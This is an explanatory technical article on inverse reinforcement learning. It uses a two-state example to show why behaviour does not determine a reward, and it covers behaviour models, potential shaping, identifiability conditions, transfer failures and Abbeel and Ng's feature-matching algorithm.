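# Heuristics in inverse reinforcement learning and the theory that would justify them

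## What it means to recover a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour the reward it is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems to act on their users' intentions, describes reinforcement learning as a mapping from rewards to behaviour and IRL as the inverse of that mapping. But many rewards map to the same behaviour, so an IRL method that returns a single reward has added information that the behaviour did not contain. Much of IRL theory is about when such additions are safe.

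Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The informal statement has barely changed since, and *Inverse reinforcement learning conditioned on brain scan* (2019) gives it in the usual form. The learner must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them.

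Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote two reasons for wanting to recover a reward from behaviour. The first is scientific. Reinforcement learning might be a good model of how humans and animals learn, but using it that way requires finding out what their reward is, and the reward can't be observed directly. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and songbird vocalisation as examples. The second reason is practical. Someone who wants to build an agent that does well in some domain can first learn the reward from a person who already does well there.

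The practical motive is that rewards are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might give +1 for actions that bring the car's speed closer to its neighbour's and −1 for actions that do the opposite. This leaves out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds another term. The designer then has to tune the terms against each other, a trade-off that recordings of real drivers already contain.

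Economists began recovering rewards from behaviour before machine-learning researchers did. *Learning agents for uncertain environments* cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on estimating labour demand and a 1994 paper by John Rust, the second author of the survey above. Rawat and Rust trace how models of sequential choice in economics and machine learning came to use nearly the same equations.

A learner could also copy the expert's actions without inferring a reward. Ng and Russell thought this would miss something, because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line in its introduction to the field. The claim is about the expert's true reward, and an algorithm may return a different one.

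### A world with two states

IRL takes its model of the world, the Markov decision process (MDP), from reinforcement learning. An MDP has five parts: the states $S$ that the agent can be in, the actions $A$ open to it, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. The next state depends only on the current state and action. In the basic IRL problem, the learner knows every part of the MDP except the reward.

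A simple example has two states, A and B, and the agent starts in A. In either state it can "stay" or "move" to the other, both actions always succeed, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each step that begins in A gives a reward of $x$, and each step that begins in B gives a reward of $y$, regardless of the action. The observed agent, called the expert, moves to B at the first step and then stays there forever.

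A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert's policy is $\pi(\text{move} \mid A) = 1$ and $\pi(\text{stay} \mid B) = 1$. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that a policy can expect to collect from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

For the expert in B this is $y + 0.9y + 0.81y + \dots = 10y$. In A it is $x + 0.9 \times 10y = x + 9y$. The Q-value asks the same question about a particular first action, after which the agent goes back to following the policy:

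$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

So an agent that dawdles in A for one step before copying the expert collects $x + 0.9(x + 9y) = 1.9x + 8.1y$.

The last definition is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

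The expert's occupancy is 1 for moving in A, 9 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results again gives $x + 9y$, the expert's value from the start. The same calculation gives the value of any policy from its occupancy measure. The occupancy measure contains everything about the behaviour and the environment that affects the total, and the reward only supplies the weights.

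The inverse problem is to find the $x$ and $y$ for which the expert's behaviour is optimal. In A, the expert's action is worth $x + 9y$ and the alternative is worth $1.9x + 8.1y$, a difference of $0.9(y - x)$. In B, staying is worth $10y$, and moving away for one step before resuming the expert's policy is worth $y + 0.9(x + 9y) = 0.9x + 9.1y$. The difference is again $0.9(y - x)$. If $y \ge x$, no single departure from the policy helps, so the policy is optimal by a standard result of dynamic programming. If $y < x$, an agent that stays in A forever earns $10x$, which is more than $x + 9y$. So the expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when $y \ge x$.

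That inequality is all the learner can infer from the behaviour. The pairs (0, 1), (5, 5.01) and (0, 0) all satisfy it. The set of all rewards that would produce the observed behaviour is called the feasible set, and it is infinite even in this tiny world.

### Three models of how the expert acts

The inequality also assumes that the expert never errs. Every IRL method needs some such assumption, called a behaviour model, to link the expert's reward to the expert's actions. Most current algorithms use one of three such models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

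Exact optimality is the one Ng and Russell used. Write $Q^*$ for the Q-values of an optimal policy. The expert then takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

Boltzmann choice allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on it:

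$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^*(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how noisy the expert is. Near zero the expert is almost perfect, and at high temperatures the choice is close to a coin toss. (Some authors, Skalse and Abate among them, write the formula with $\beta = 1/\alpha$.)

The third model changes the expert's objective instead of adding noise to its choices. A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy $H$, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

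$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi'(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

The solution has the same exponential form as Boltzmann choice, but with "soft" Q-values in place of $Q^*$. The recursion for these values replaces the value of the best next action with $\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s',a')/\alpha)$, a smoothed maximum over all next actions.

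A Boltzmann expert errs now but rates each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, whereas a soft-optimal expert takes its own future randomness into account. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with two train routes, a direct one and one that is slightly faster if the traveller catches every connection. A traveller who never makes mistakes takes the faster route, but one who sometimes does may prefer the direct one. The entropy term roughly captures that caution.

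In a third reading, from economics, the agent optimises exactly and has no taste for randomness, but the observer cannot see part of its payoff. If the hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices follow the soft-optimal formula. Rawat and Rust prefer this account, and remark that it is not clear why anybody would care about the entropy of a policy. The hidden-payoff and entropy accounts predict the same action frequencies, so we cannot tell them apart from observed choices alone.

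How much rides on the behaviour model shows up in the two-state world as soon as the expert is less than perfectly consistent. Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of the action that leads to B or keeps the agent there is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-0.9\,(y-x)/\alpha\big)}$$

in both states. Soft-optimality happens to give the same formula here, because under either model B is worth exactly $y - x$ more than A. In less symmetrical environments the two come apart. Suppose the expert takes the B-ward action 71% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$ the learner concludes that $y - x$ is about 1, and with $\alpha = 2$ that it is about 2. A learner that assumes exact optimality has to conclude that $x = y$, since a perfect agent takes two different actions in the same state only if they are equally good. One record of behaviour, then, supports a gap of 1, a gap of 2 or no gap at all.

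### Where the heuristics enter

The behaviour model is the first of four choices that every method makes, openly or not.

1. The behaviour model, together with its temperature if it has one.
2. The class of rewards. The reward may depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the next state as well. It may be a weighted sum of features that a designer supplies, as in the helicopter work that Arora and Doshi describe, where the pilot's preferences ranged over 24 features. It may also be enormous. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps data on 110 million trips went into a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. In the two-state world, letting the payoff depend on the action turns two unknown numbers into four.
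3. The selection rule, which picks one reward out of the feasible set. Ng and Russell look for the one that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives.
4. The way of reading the reward out. Some methods end with a probability distribution over rewards, or with a classifier that tells the expert's actions from the learner's, and it takes a further recipe to turn that object into a reward.

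A step in this sequence is heuristic if it settles the answer but neither the data nor a theorem requires it. In the earlier example of the exactly optimal expert, a method that confines both payoffs to the range from 0 to 1 and then maximises the gap between them returns $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. The data require only that $y \ge x$, and the exact values come from the method's choice of range and its decision to maximise the gap.

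Ng and Russell openly called their own criteria "natural heuristics". Ramachandran and Amir, who start from a prior (a probability distribution over rewards held before seeing any behaviour), reported strong improvements over "previous heuristic-based approaches". That may be a fair summary of their experiments, but it is a little generous to their own method, because neither the prior nor the Boltzmann formula comes from the data. The Bayesian approach does make these assumptions explicit, which has some value because readers can then dispute them.

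Whether a step is justified depends on what the reward is for. A step with no justification for one purpose may have a good one for another, so calling it a heuristic is not in itself a criticism.

### Imitation, recovery and transfer

Imitation is the least demanding reason to recover a reward. The learner optimises the recovered reward and succeeds if its behaviour earns about as much as the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) prove that their algorithm meets this standard, though they concede that it may never find the expert's reward. Arora and Doshi also favour comparing values over counting the states in which learner and expert act differently, since one wrong action at a critical moment can ruin the whole task.

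A reward that fits the data is not always enough even to imitate the expert. The reward $x = y = 0$ makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so a learner that maximises it may stay in A forever. If the expert's true reward is $x = 0$, $y = 1$, that learner earns 0 while the expert earned 9.

Recovering a reward means finding the true one, up to harmless changes. For an expert who optimises exactly, adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is harmless. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where a false account of the expert's intentions is acceptable as long as it helps, from using IRL to learn what a person wants, where the account must be true. In the two-state world with one payoff per state, recovery cannot fail in an interesting way, because a shift and a rescaling turn every pair with $y > x$ into (0, 1), but it fails easily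 once payoffs can depend on actions.

The third standard is transfer, which means that the recovered reward should still give the right behaviour after the environment changes. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the purpose of the field as finding the rewards and then forecasting behaviour, "possibly under a different environment". Economists depend on transfer. Denmark, for example, has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and they have varied so little that past data cannot show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what would happen under other rates. Those predictions would be worthless if the estimated preferences only redescribed how Danes behave under the existing tax.

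A redescription of that kind is easy to build. Let the true reward be 1 for each step in B and 0 in A, and suppose the learner infers a reward of 1 for choosing "move" in A, 1 for choosing "stay" in B, and 0 otherwise. The expert's policy is the only optimal one under this reward, so the learner imitates the expert perfectly. Now suppose state A changes so that "stay" leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A. The expert would switch to "stay" and earn 9. Under the learner's reward, choosing "move" in A for ever is worth 10 and going to B is worth only 9, so the learner remains in A and earns a true reward of 0.

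According to Arora and Doshi, Russell originally argued for learning rewards rather than policies because even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward stays as good as before. This is true of the expert's actual reward. But the learner's reward in the rewired world only restated the expert's policy, so it failed where the policy would have failed. Skalse and Abate find that under each of the three standard behaviour models, a reward can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly and still come with no guarantee of robust transfer to a new environment.

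## Why behaviour does not determine the reward

An expert who never errs in the two-state world shows the learner only that $y \ge x$. Larger worlds give more inequalities of the same kind, and a noisy expert gives more information than inequalities alone, but neither determines the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* traces this problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost.

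### The inequality for an optimal expert

Ng and Russell worked out the general condition for a finite world in which the reward depends only on the state and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Write the rewards as a vector $r$ with one entry per state. Let $P_E$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of the next state under the expert's action. The expert's values satisfy $V = r + \gamma P_E V$, and solving for $V$ gives

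$$V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} r$$

Now let the expert try some other action $a$ for one step, with transition matrix $P_a$, before going back to its policy. The current state pays the same either way, so only the next state matters, and the departure fails to pay exactly when $P_a V \le P_E V$. Substituting for $V$ gives the inequality:

$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} r \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

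A policy is optimal exactly when no one-step departure improves on it, so the feasible set consists of all rewards that satisfy this inequality in every row.

In the two-state world, where $V = (x + 9y,\ 10y)$, each row of the inequality either holds trivially or reduces to $y \ge x$, the condition already found.

The zero reward satisfies the inequality in any world and for any expert, since it makes the left-hand side zero. So does any constant reward, because every state then has the same value and it makes no difference where an action leads. A strict inequality rules out these rewards but doesn't help much, because any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions. The feasible set is therefore a cone, and the data give no reason to prefer one point in it to another.

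Knowing every optimal action in every state is not enough to rank the other policies. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in a world with one state and two actions, there are always two rewards that have the same optimal actions but rank some pair of suboptimal policies differently.

### A noisy expert reveals more

A soft-optimal expert takes every action some of the time, and the frequencies carry information about how much better one action is than another. Suppose the learner has watched for so long that it knows $\pi(a \mid s)$ exactly, and also knows the transitions, the discount and the temperature $\alpha$. Write $V(s)$ for the smoothed maximum $\alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$ of the soft Q-values. The soft-optimal formula is then

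$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Subtracting this equation for one action from the same equation for another removes $V(s)$:

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

So the policy determines the differences between Q-values within a state but not their level, because adding 100 to every Q-value in a state changes no probability. In the two-state world with true rewards $x = 0$, $y = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the expert takes the action towards B 71% of the time. From this the learner can infer that the action is worth 0.9 more than the alternative, but not how much of the 0.9 is immediate reward and how much is expected future reward from being in B.

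To see what this does to the reward, use $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$ and rearrange:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The learner knows everything on the right except $V$. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that behaviour does not constrain $V$. Replacing $V$ with any function $v$ of the state gives a reward that produces the expert's policy. We can check this by taking the reward built from $v$ and trying $Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Because the probabilities in each state add up to one, the smoothed maximum of these Q-values is exactly $v(s)$. They therefore satisfy the soft recursion, which has only one solution, and the policy they imply is $\pi$.

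Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Two rewards built from different functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ differ by

$$r_2(s,a) - r_1(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\varphi(s') - \varphi(s), \qquad \varphi = v_1 - v_2$$

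This is potential shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\varphi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping does not change optimal behaviour. For a soft-optimal expert the converse also holds, so the policy determines the reward up to shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving this in 2002 for the version of the model used in economics.

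Skalse and Abate show that Boltzmann choice leaves the same ambiguity. They also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds to the ambiguity because reward can then be moved between an action's possible outcomes as long as the average stays the same. None of this matters if the reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, because all the feasible rewards rank all policies identically there. Observing a noisy expert is therefore more useful than observing a perfect one.

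### The logarithm of the policy is a reward

The simplest choice is $v = 0$, and it gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

In the two-state world, this reward is −0.34 for the action towards B and −1.24 for the other action, in both states. An agent that maximises this reward plus the entropy bonus reproduces the expert's frequencies exactly. But the formula only restates how often the expert took each action and doesn't encode that B is the better state.

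Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to the common use of a constant reward as proof that IRL is hopeless. They are right that under soft-optimality a constant reward can't explain all behaviour, since it predicts an agent that picks every action equally often. But the log-policy reward supports the same argument better, because it explains any policy that gives every action some probability. It would fit a skilled driver, a drunk driver, and a driver who hated the destination and steered badly on purpose.

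If the reward may depend freely on state and action, a perfect fit is guaranteed whatever the data, so it is no evidence that the learner has recovered the true reward. A fit is evidence only if the method restricts the rewards enough that some behaviour would not have fitted. The same caution applies to using a language model's log-probabilities as a reward.

The soft value of the log-policy reward is zero in every state, whatever the transitions or the discount. An agent that optimises this reward therefore follows the same policy in every environment, so transferring the reward is the same as copying the expert's actions.

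### Swapping the actions

The log-policy reward looks suspicious, but shaping can also turn the true reward into one that fails. For example, the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, and we can give A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 5. Shaping adds 0.9 times the next state's potential to each entry and subtracts the current state's potential. We then store the results by state and action, as most of the formulas above do.

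| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Leads to | Leads to after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | A | B |
| A, move | 0 | 4.5 | B | A |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.5 | B | A |
| B, move | 1 | −4 | A | B |

In the original world, moving to B and staying there is worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$, as before, and a soft-optimal agent still chooses the action toward B 71% of the time. The reward of 4.5 for moving to B offsets the lower rewards for staying there.

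If the two actions swap effects, "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is. The shaped reward still gives 4.5 for "move" in A, so an agent that optimises it can collect 4.5 a step by remaining there, for a total of 45. A single trip to B and back before remaining in A would reduce the total to 36.9. The agent therefore never reaches B and, as in the earlier rewired world, earns a true reward of 0. A soft-optimal agent with the log-policy reward does only a little better. It keeps its old policy and spends 71% of its time in A, while the expert would spend 71% in B.

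Storing the shaped reward by current and next state would have prevented this, because the agent would then receive the 4.5 for moving from A to B however it made the move. It would not protect against a change in the discount. If B has a potential of −5 instead, moving from A to B gives a reward of −4.5, and each further step in B gives 1.5. At the original discount of 0.9, the move is still worth 9. At a discount of 0.5 it is worth −3, so the agent stays in A, although the true reward would still send it to B.

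If the reward can depend on the next state, even a tiny change in the transitions can make a learned reward badly wrong. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, and the learner's reward adds a million to one and subtracts a million from the other. The two cancel on average, so the expert's behaviour can't rule this reward out. But if the odds shift to 51 against 49, the action looks better by 20,000. Skalse and Abate generalise this using a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1. After any change in the transitions, however small, the feasible set contains two rewards at distance 1 in the new environment. The same is true of any change in the discount, as long as actions affect where the agent goes. These are worst cases, and an actual method may well pick a better reward, but that would be due to its selection rule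 rather than the data.

### What settles the reward, and at what price

A common remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state world, the reward in A must then be the same whether the formula uses "stay" or "move", so $v(B) - v(A) = 1$, and the learner recovers the true gap between the states. Behaviour can sometimes show that the assumption is false. If the expert had chosen the B-ward action 71% of the time in A and 90% in B, no state-only reward would have fitted. But finding a state-only reward that fits the behaviour doesn't prove the assumption. An expert who is indifferent between the states and gets a reward of 0.9 for each B-ward action also chooses it 71% of the time, and the learner would wrongly infer that this expert prefers B.

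Even a state-only reward can be identified only in some environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that the policy determines such a reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant function of the next state has, in each state, the same expected value under every action. When transitions are deterministic, this condition can be checked on a graph that links two states whenever the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The links must connect all the states, directly or through others.

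A world that alternates between day states and night states fails this test. Adding 1 to the reward of every day state and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from the reward of every night state leaves behaviour unchanged, because after discounting, the change at each day state cancels the change at the night state that follows. When outcomes are random, the graph test still works if every state offers as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as there are possible next states. Two actions are too few for three possible next states, so in that case the learner has to use the general condition.

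Kim and colleagues keep rewards that depend on state and action, and use a deadline to identify them. They study deterministic worlds in which a soft-optimal expert acts for a fixed number of steps, with the same reward function at each step. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the learner can compare the frequencies of two trajectories from the same start to find the difference between their totals. Each total is a sum of entries in the reward table, and with enough different trajectories the learner can solve for the entries.

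The two-state world shows why shaping can change behaviour when there is a deadline. On the last step there are no later rewards to consider, so an expert with the true reward picks either action with equal probability. An expert with the shaped reward would still receive the 4.5 that shaping adds for moving, and would choose "move" in A about 99% of the time.

Kim and colleagues prove that, when the agent can get from any state and action to any other, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, given enough steps, exactly when no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. One state where the agent can stand still is enough to meet this cycle condition. They therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences to build a maze in which the mouse can stay put. That is easy to do, but the theorem also requires the mouse to plan for a deadline that the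 experimenter knows, which seems much harder to arrange.

When there is no deadline, the learner can observe behaviour under the same preferences in two environments. Each environment has its own unknown $v$, but a single reward must fit both. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant if their transitions or discounts differ enough that no non-constant shaping of the reward in one is also a non-constant shaping in the other.

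The swapped world meets the condition. Under the true reward, the expert will now mostly choose "stay" in A, whereas under the shaped reward it would choose "move" more than 99.9% of the time, so a few observations would be enough to rule out the shaped reward. Keeping the transitions and changing the discount from 0.9 to 0.5 would also work. Either approach requires finding a second environment and being confident that the expert's reward is the same in both. Two environments that barely differ may meet the condition in theory but be useless in practice, because small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the inferred reward.

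Econometricians usually take another route and declare one reward in each state to be known. Kang presents Magnac and Thesmar's proof that this is enough. Let $a_s$ be the anchor action in state $s$, with a reward of zero. The formula for the reward then becomes an equation for the value function alone:

$$V(s) = -\alpha \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a_s)\, V(s')$$

The equation has one solution because $\gamma$ is less than 1. Substituting that solution into the formula gives the reward of every other action. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and the model includes the cost of a new engine.

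Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is correct for fit, but the choice of anchor matters for transfer. Suppose an economist sets the reward of "stay" to zero in both states of the two-state world, although in B it pays 1. The equation gives values of about 12.4 in A and 3.4 in B, and the recovered reward pays 9 for moving from A to B and −9 for moving back. This reward fits the expert perfectly, but after the swap, an agent with it remains in A and collects 9 per step. An anchor supports transfer only if its value is true, and the observed behaviour can't show whether it is.

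A more recent approach looks for a simple reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because every time step has its own free function $v$. One of their methods picks the reward that changes least often. Working backwards from the end, it keeps the reward constant for as many steps as is consistent with the behaviour, then starts a new one. They prove that this efficiently finds the smallest possible number of changes. Their other method looks for rewards that a small number of features can express. This amounts to minimising the rank of a matrix, and they solve an easier approximation of that problem.

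The proof is about the number of changes. It doesn't show that the expert's reward has the fewest, or that only one reward achieves the minimum. When several do, the algorithm may return any of them. So sparsity is a selection rule, based on the reasonable hunch that people's goals don't change constantly. Shehab and colleagues report that their rewards transfer better than those of existing methods in several gridworlds. This is encouraging, but one would expect the rule to do well in a gridworld whose true reward rarely changes. Bayesian methods average over the feasible set without shrinking it, using weights that come from a prior.

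### Predictions that don't need the reward

Even when the environment changes, ambiguity about the reward sometimes doesn't affect predictions of behaviour. Kim and colleagues point out that econometricians distinguish whether data determine a prediction from whether they determine the reward, and cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues from 2015. The simplest case where the ambiguity doesn't matter follows from the shaping theorem. Suppose the change adds a known amount to some payoffs but leaves the transitions and the discount the same. Two feasible rewards that differed by shaping before the change still differ by the same shaping afterwards, so they predict the same behaviour.

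Suppose, for instance, that the expert will receive a penalty of 0.5 for every step that begins in B. With the true reward, the gap between the states falls from 1 to 0.5, and the share of B-ward actions drops from 71% to 61%. The shaped reward from the table and the log-policy reward also give 61%, even though the log-policy reward contains no information about why the expert wanted to be in B. The learner does need to know $\alpha$, because a penalty of 0.5 matters more to an expert with weak preferences than to one with strong ones.

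The Danish car tax is partly a change of this kind, since it alters what a car costs but not what the car does. An economist still has to know how much buyers care about money and work out how a lower tax on new cars would affect used-car prices.

Forecasts are usually less reliable when the transitions change, as the swapped world shows. There is also an unavoidable trade-off between prediction and learning. If every feasible reward implies the same behaviour in a new environment, as with the toll, the learner can safely forecast behaviour there but would learn nothing more about the reward from watching the expert. In the swapped world, the feasible rewards imply different behaviour, so a forecast could be badly wrong, but a few observations of the expert would be very informative.

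## Why a wrong reward can still produce the right behaviour

Abbeel and Ng proved that a learner can do as well as the expert without finding the expert's reward. Their proof is still the best explanation of why IRL works, although it covers only imitation.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The vector $\phi(s)$ holds $k$ numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state, such as whether a car has just hit another car or which lane it is in. The learner knows the features but not the weights $w$. To fix the scale, Abbeel and Ng also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

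The weights don't change over time, so they can be taken outside the sum that defines a policy's value:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$, called the policy's feature expectations, gives the discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are.

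In the two-state world, let one feature be 1 in A and the other be 1 in B. Feature expectations are then just discounted visits, so the expert has (1, 9) as before, and a learner that waits one step before moving has (1.9, 8.1). The difference between them is (0.9, −0.9), a vector of length 1.27. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this length into a bound on the gap in value:

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|$$

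So for any weight vector of length at most 1, the late learner's value is within 1.27 of the expert's. The gap is 0.9 with weights (0, 1) and reaches 1.27 with weights (−0.71, 0.71). Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1. Any such vector also has length at most 1, so the bound covers every reward they allow.

The learner doesn't need to know the weights. It can estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging the features over recordings of the expert, and then it only has to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to that estimate. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, because the inequality holds for any two policies.

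The bound depends on the scale of the features. Suppose a designer records being in B as 0.01 instead of 1. The true weight on that feature is then 100, and the same distance between feature expectations allows a loss a hundred times larger. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, call correct scaling a hidden assumption of Abbeel and Ng's method. In their 10 × 10 gridworlds, the average error of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm rose from 0.05 to 0.25 when they added noise to the features, while the error of their own method stayed below 0.02. This error measures how far the learner's action probabilities were from the expert's. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only a similar value, so the experiment shows the risk of badly chosen features but is weaker evidence against the guarantee.

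### Guess a reward, plan, repeat

Rewards come back in as a way of finding a policy that matches. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, in a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, the error the designer will tolerate.
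4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

At the end, the learner can mix the policies on its list by picking one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each policy.

This averaging is also why the loop converges. The margin $t$ equals the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture, and the weights from step 2 point from that mixture towards the expert. The next policy is optimal for those weights, so it goes at least as far in that direction as the expert does. Adding a little of it to the mixture therefore brings the mixture closer. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of order

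$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2 \epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$$

They also show that $\frac{2k}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ recordings of the expert are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. In the two-state world, this comes to about 1,750 recordings for a 95% chance of being within 1 of the expert's value. Nothing in that world is random, so a single recording would be enough, and the formula is very loose. More importantly, the formula depends on the number of features and not on the number of states.

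If the true reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the fit.

### What happens to the reward

The expert is now the agent that waits one step, with feature expectations (1.9, 8.1). It is slow, but its true reward is still 0 in A and 1 in B.

Suppose the loop starts with the policy of staying in A forever, which has feature expectations (10, 0). The weights that give the expert the largest margin over this policy are (−0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 11.5. The optimal policy for those weights goes straight to B and has feature expectations (1, 9). In the next round, no weights let the expert beat both policies, because the policy that goes straight to B beats the expert if B has the higher weight, and the policy that stays in A does if A has the higher weight. The largest possible margin is 0, and only equal weights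 on A and B achieve it, so the loop stops at a reward that is the same in both states.

The imitation is nonetheless perfect by Abbeel and Ng's standard. A mixture that uses the prompt policy 90% of the time and stays in A the other 10% has feature expectations of (1.9, 8.1), so its expected reward equals the expert's under any weights. But no single run looks like the expert's. Nine runs in ten are faster, and in the tenth the learner never reaches B. The guarantee covers only the average, so it may not be enough for somebody who needs every run to go well.

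Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a designer could inspect the policies on the list and pick one. At least one of these policies must come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's value under the true reward. In this example, that is the prompt policy, which earns 9 against the expert's 8.1. But to choose it, the designer must already know that B is the better state.

The margin shrinks like this whenever the algorithm works, because it measures the remaining distance between the expert and the mixture. Once that distance is tiny, the direction of the last weight vector depends on the small error left. With few recordings, much of that error may be sampling noise in the estimate of $\mu_E$.

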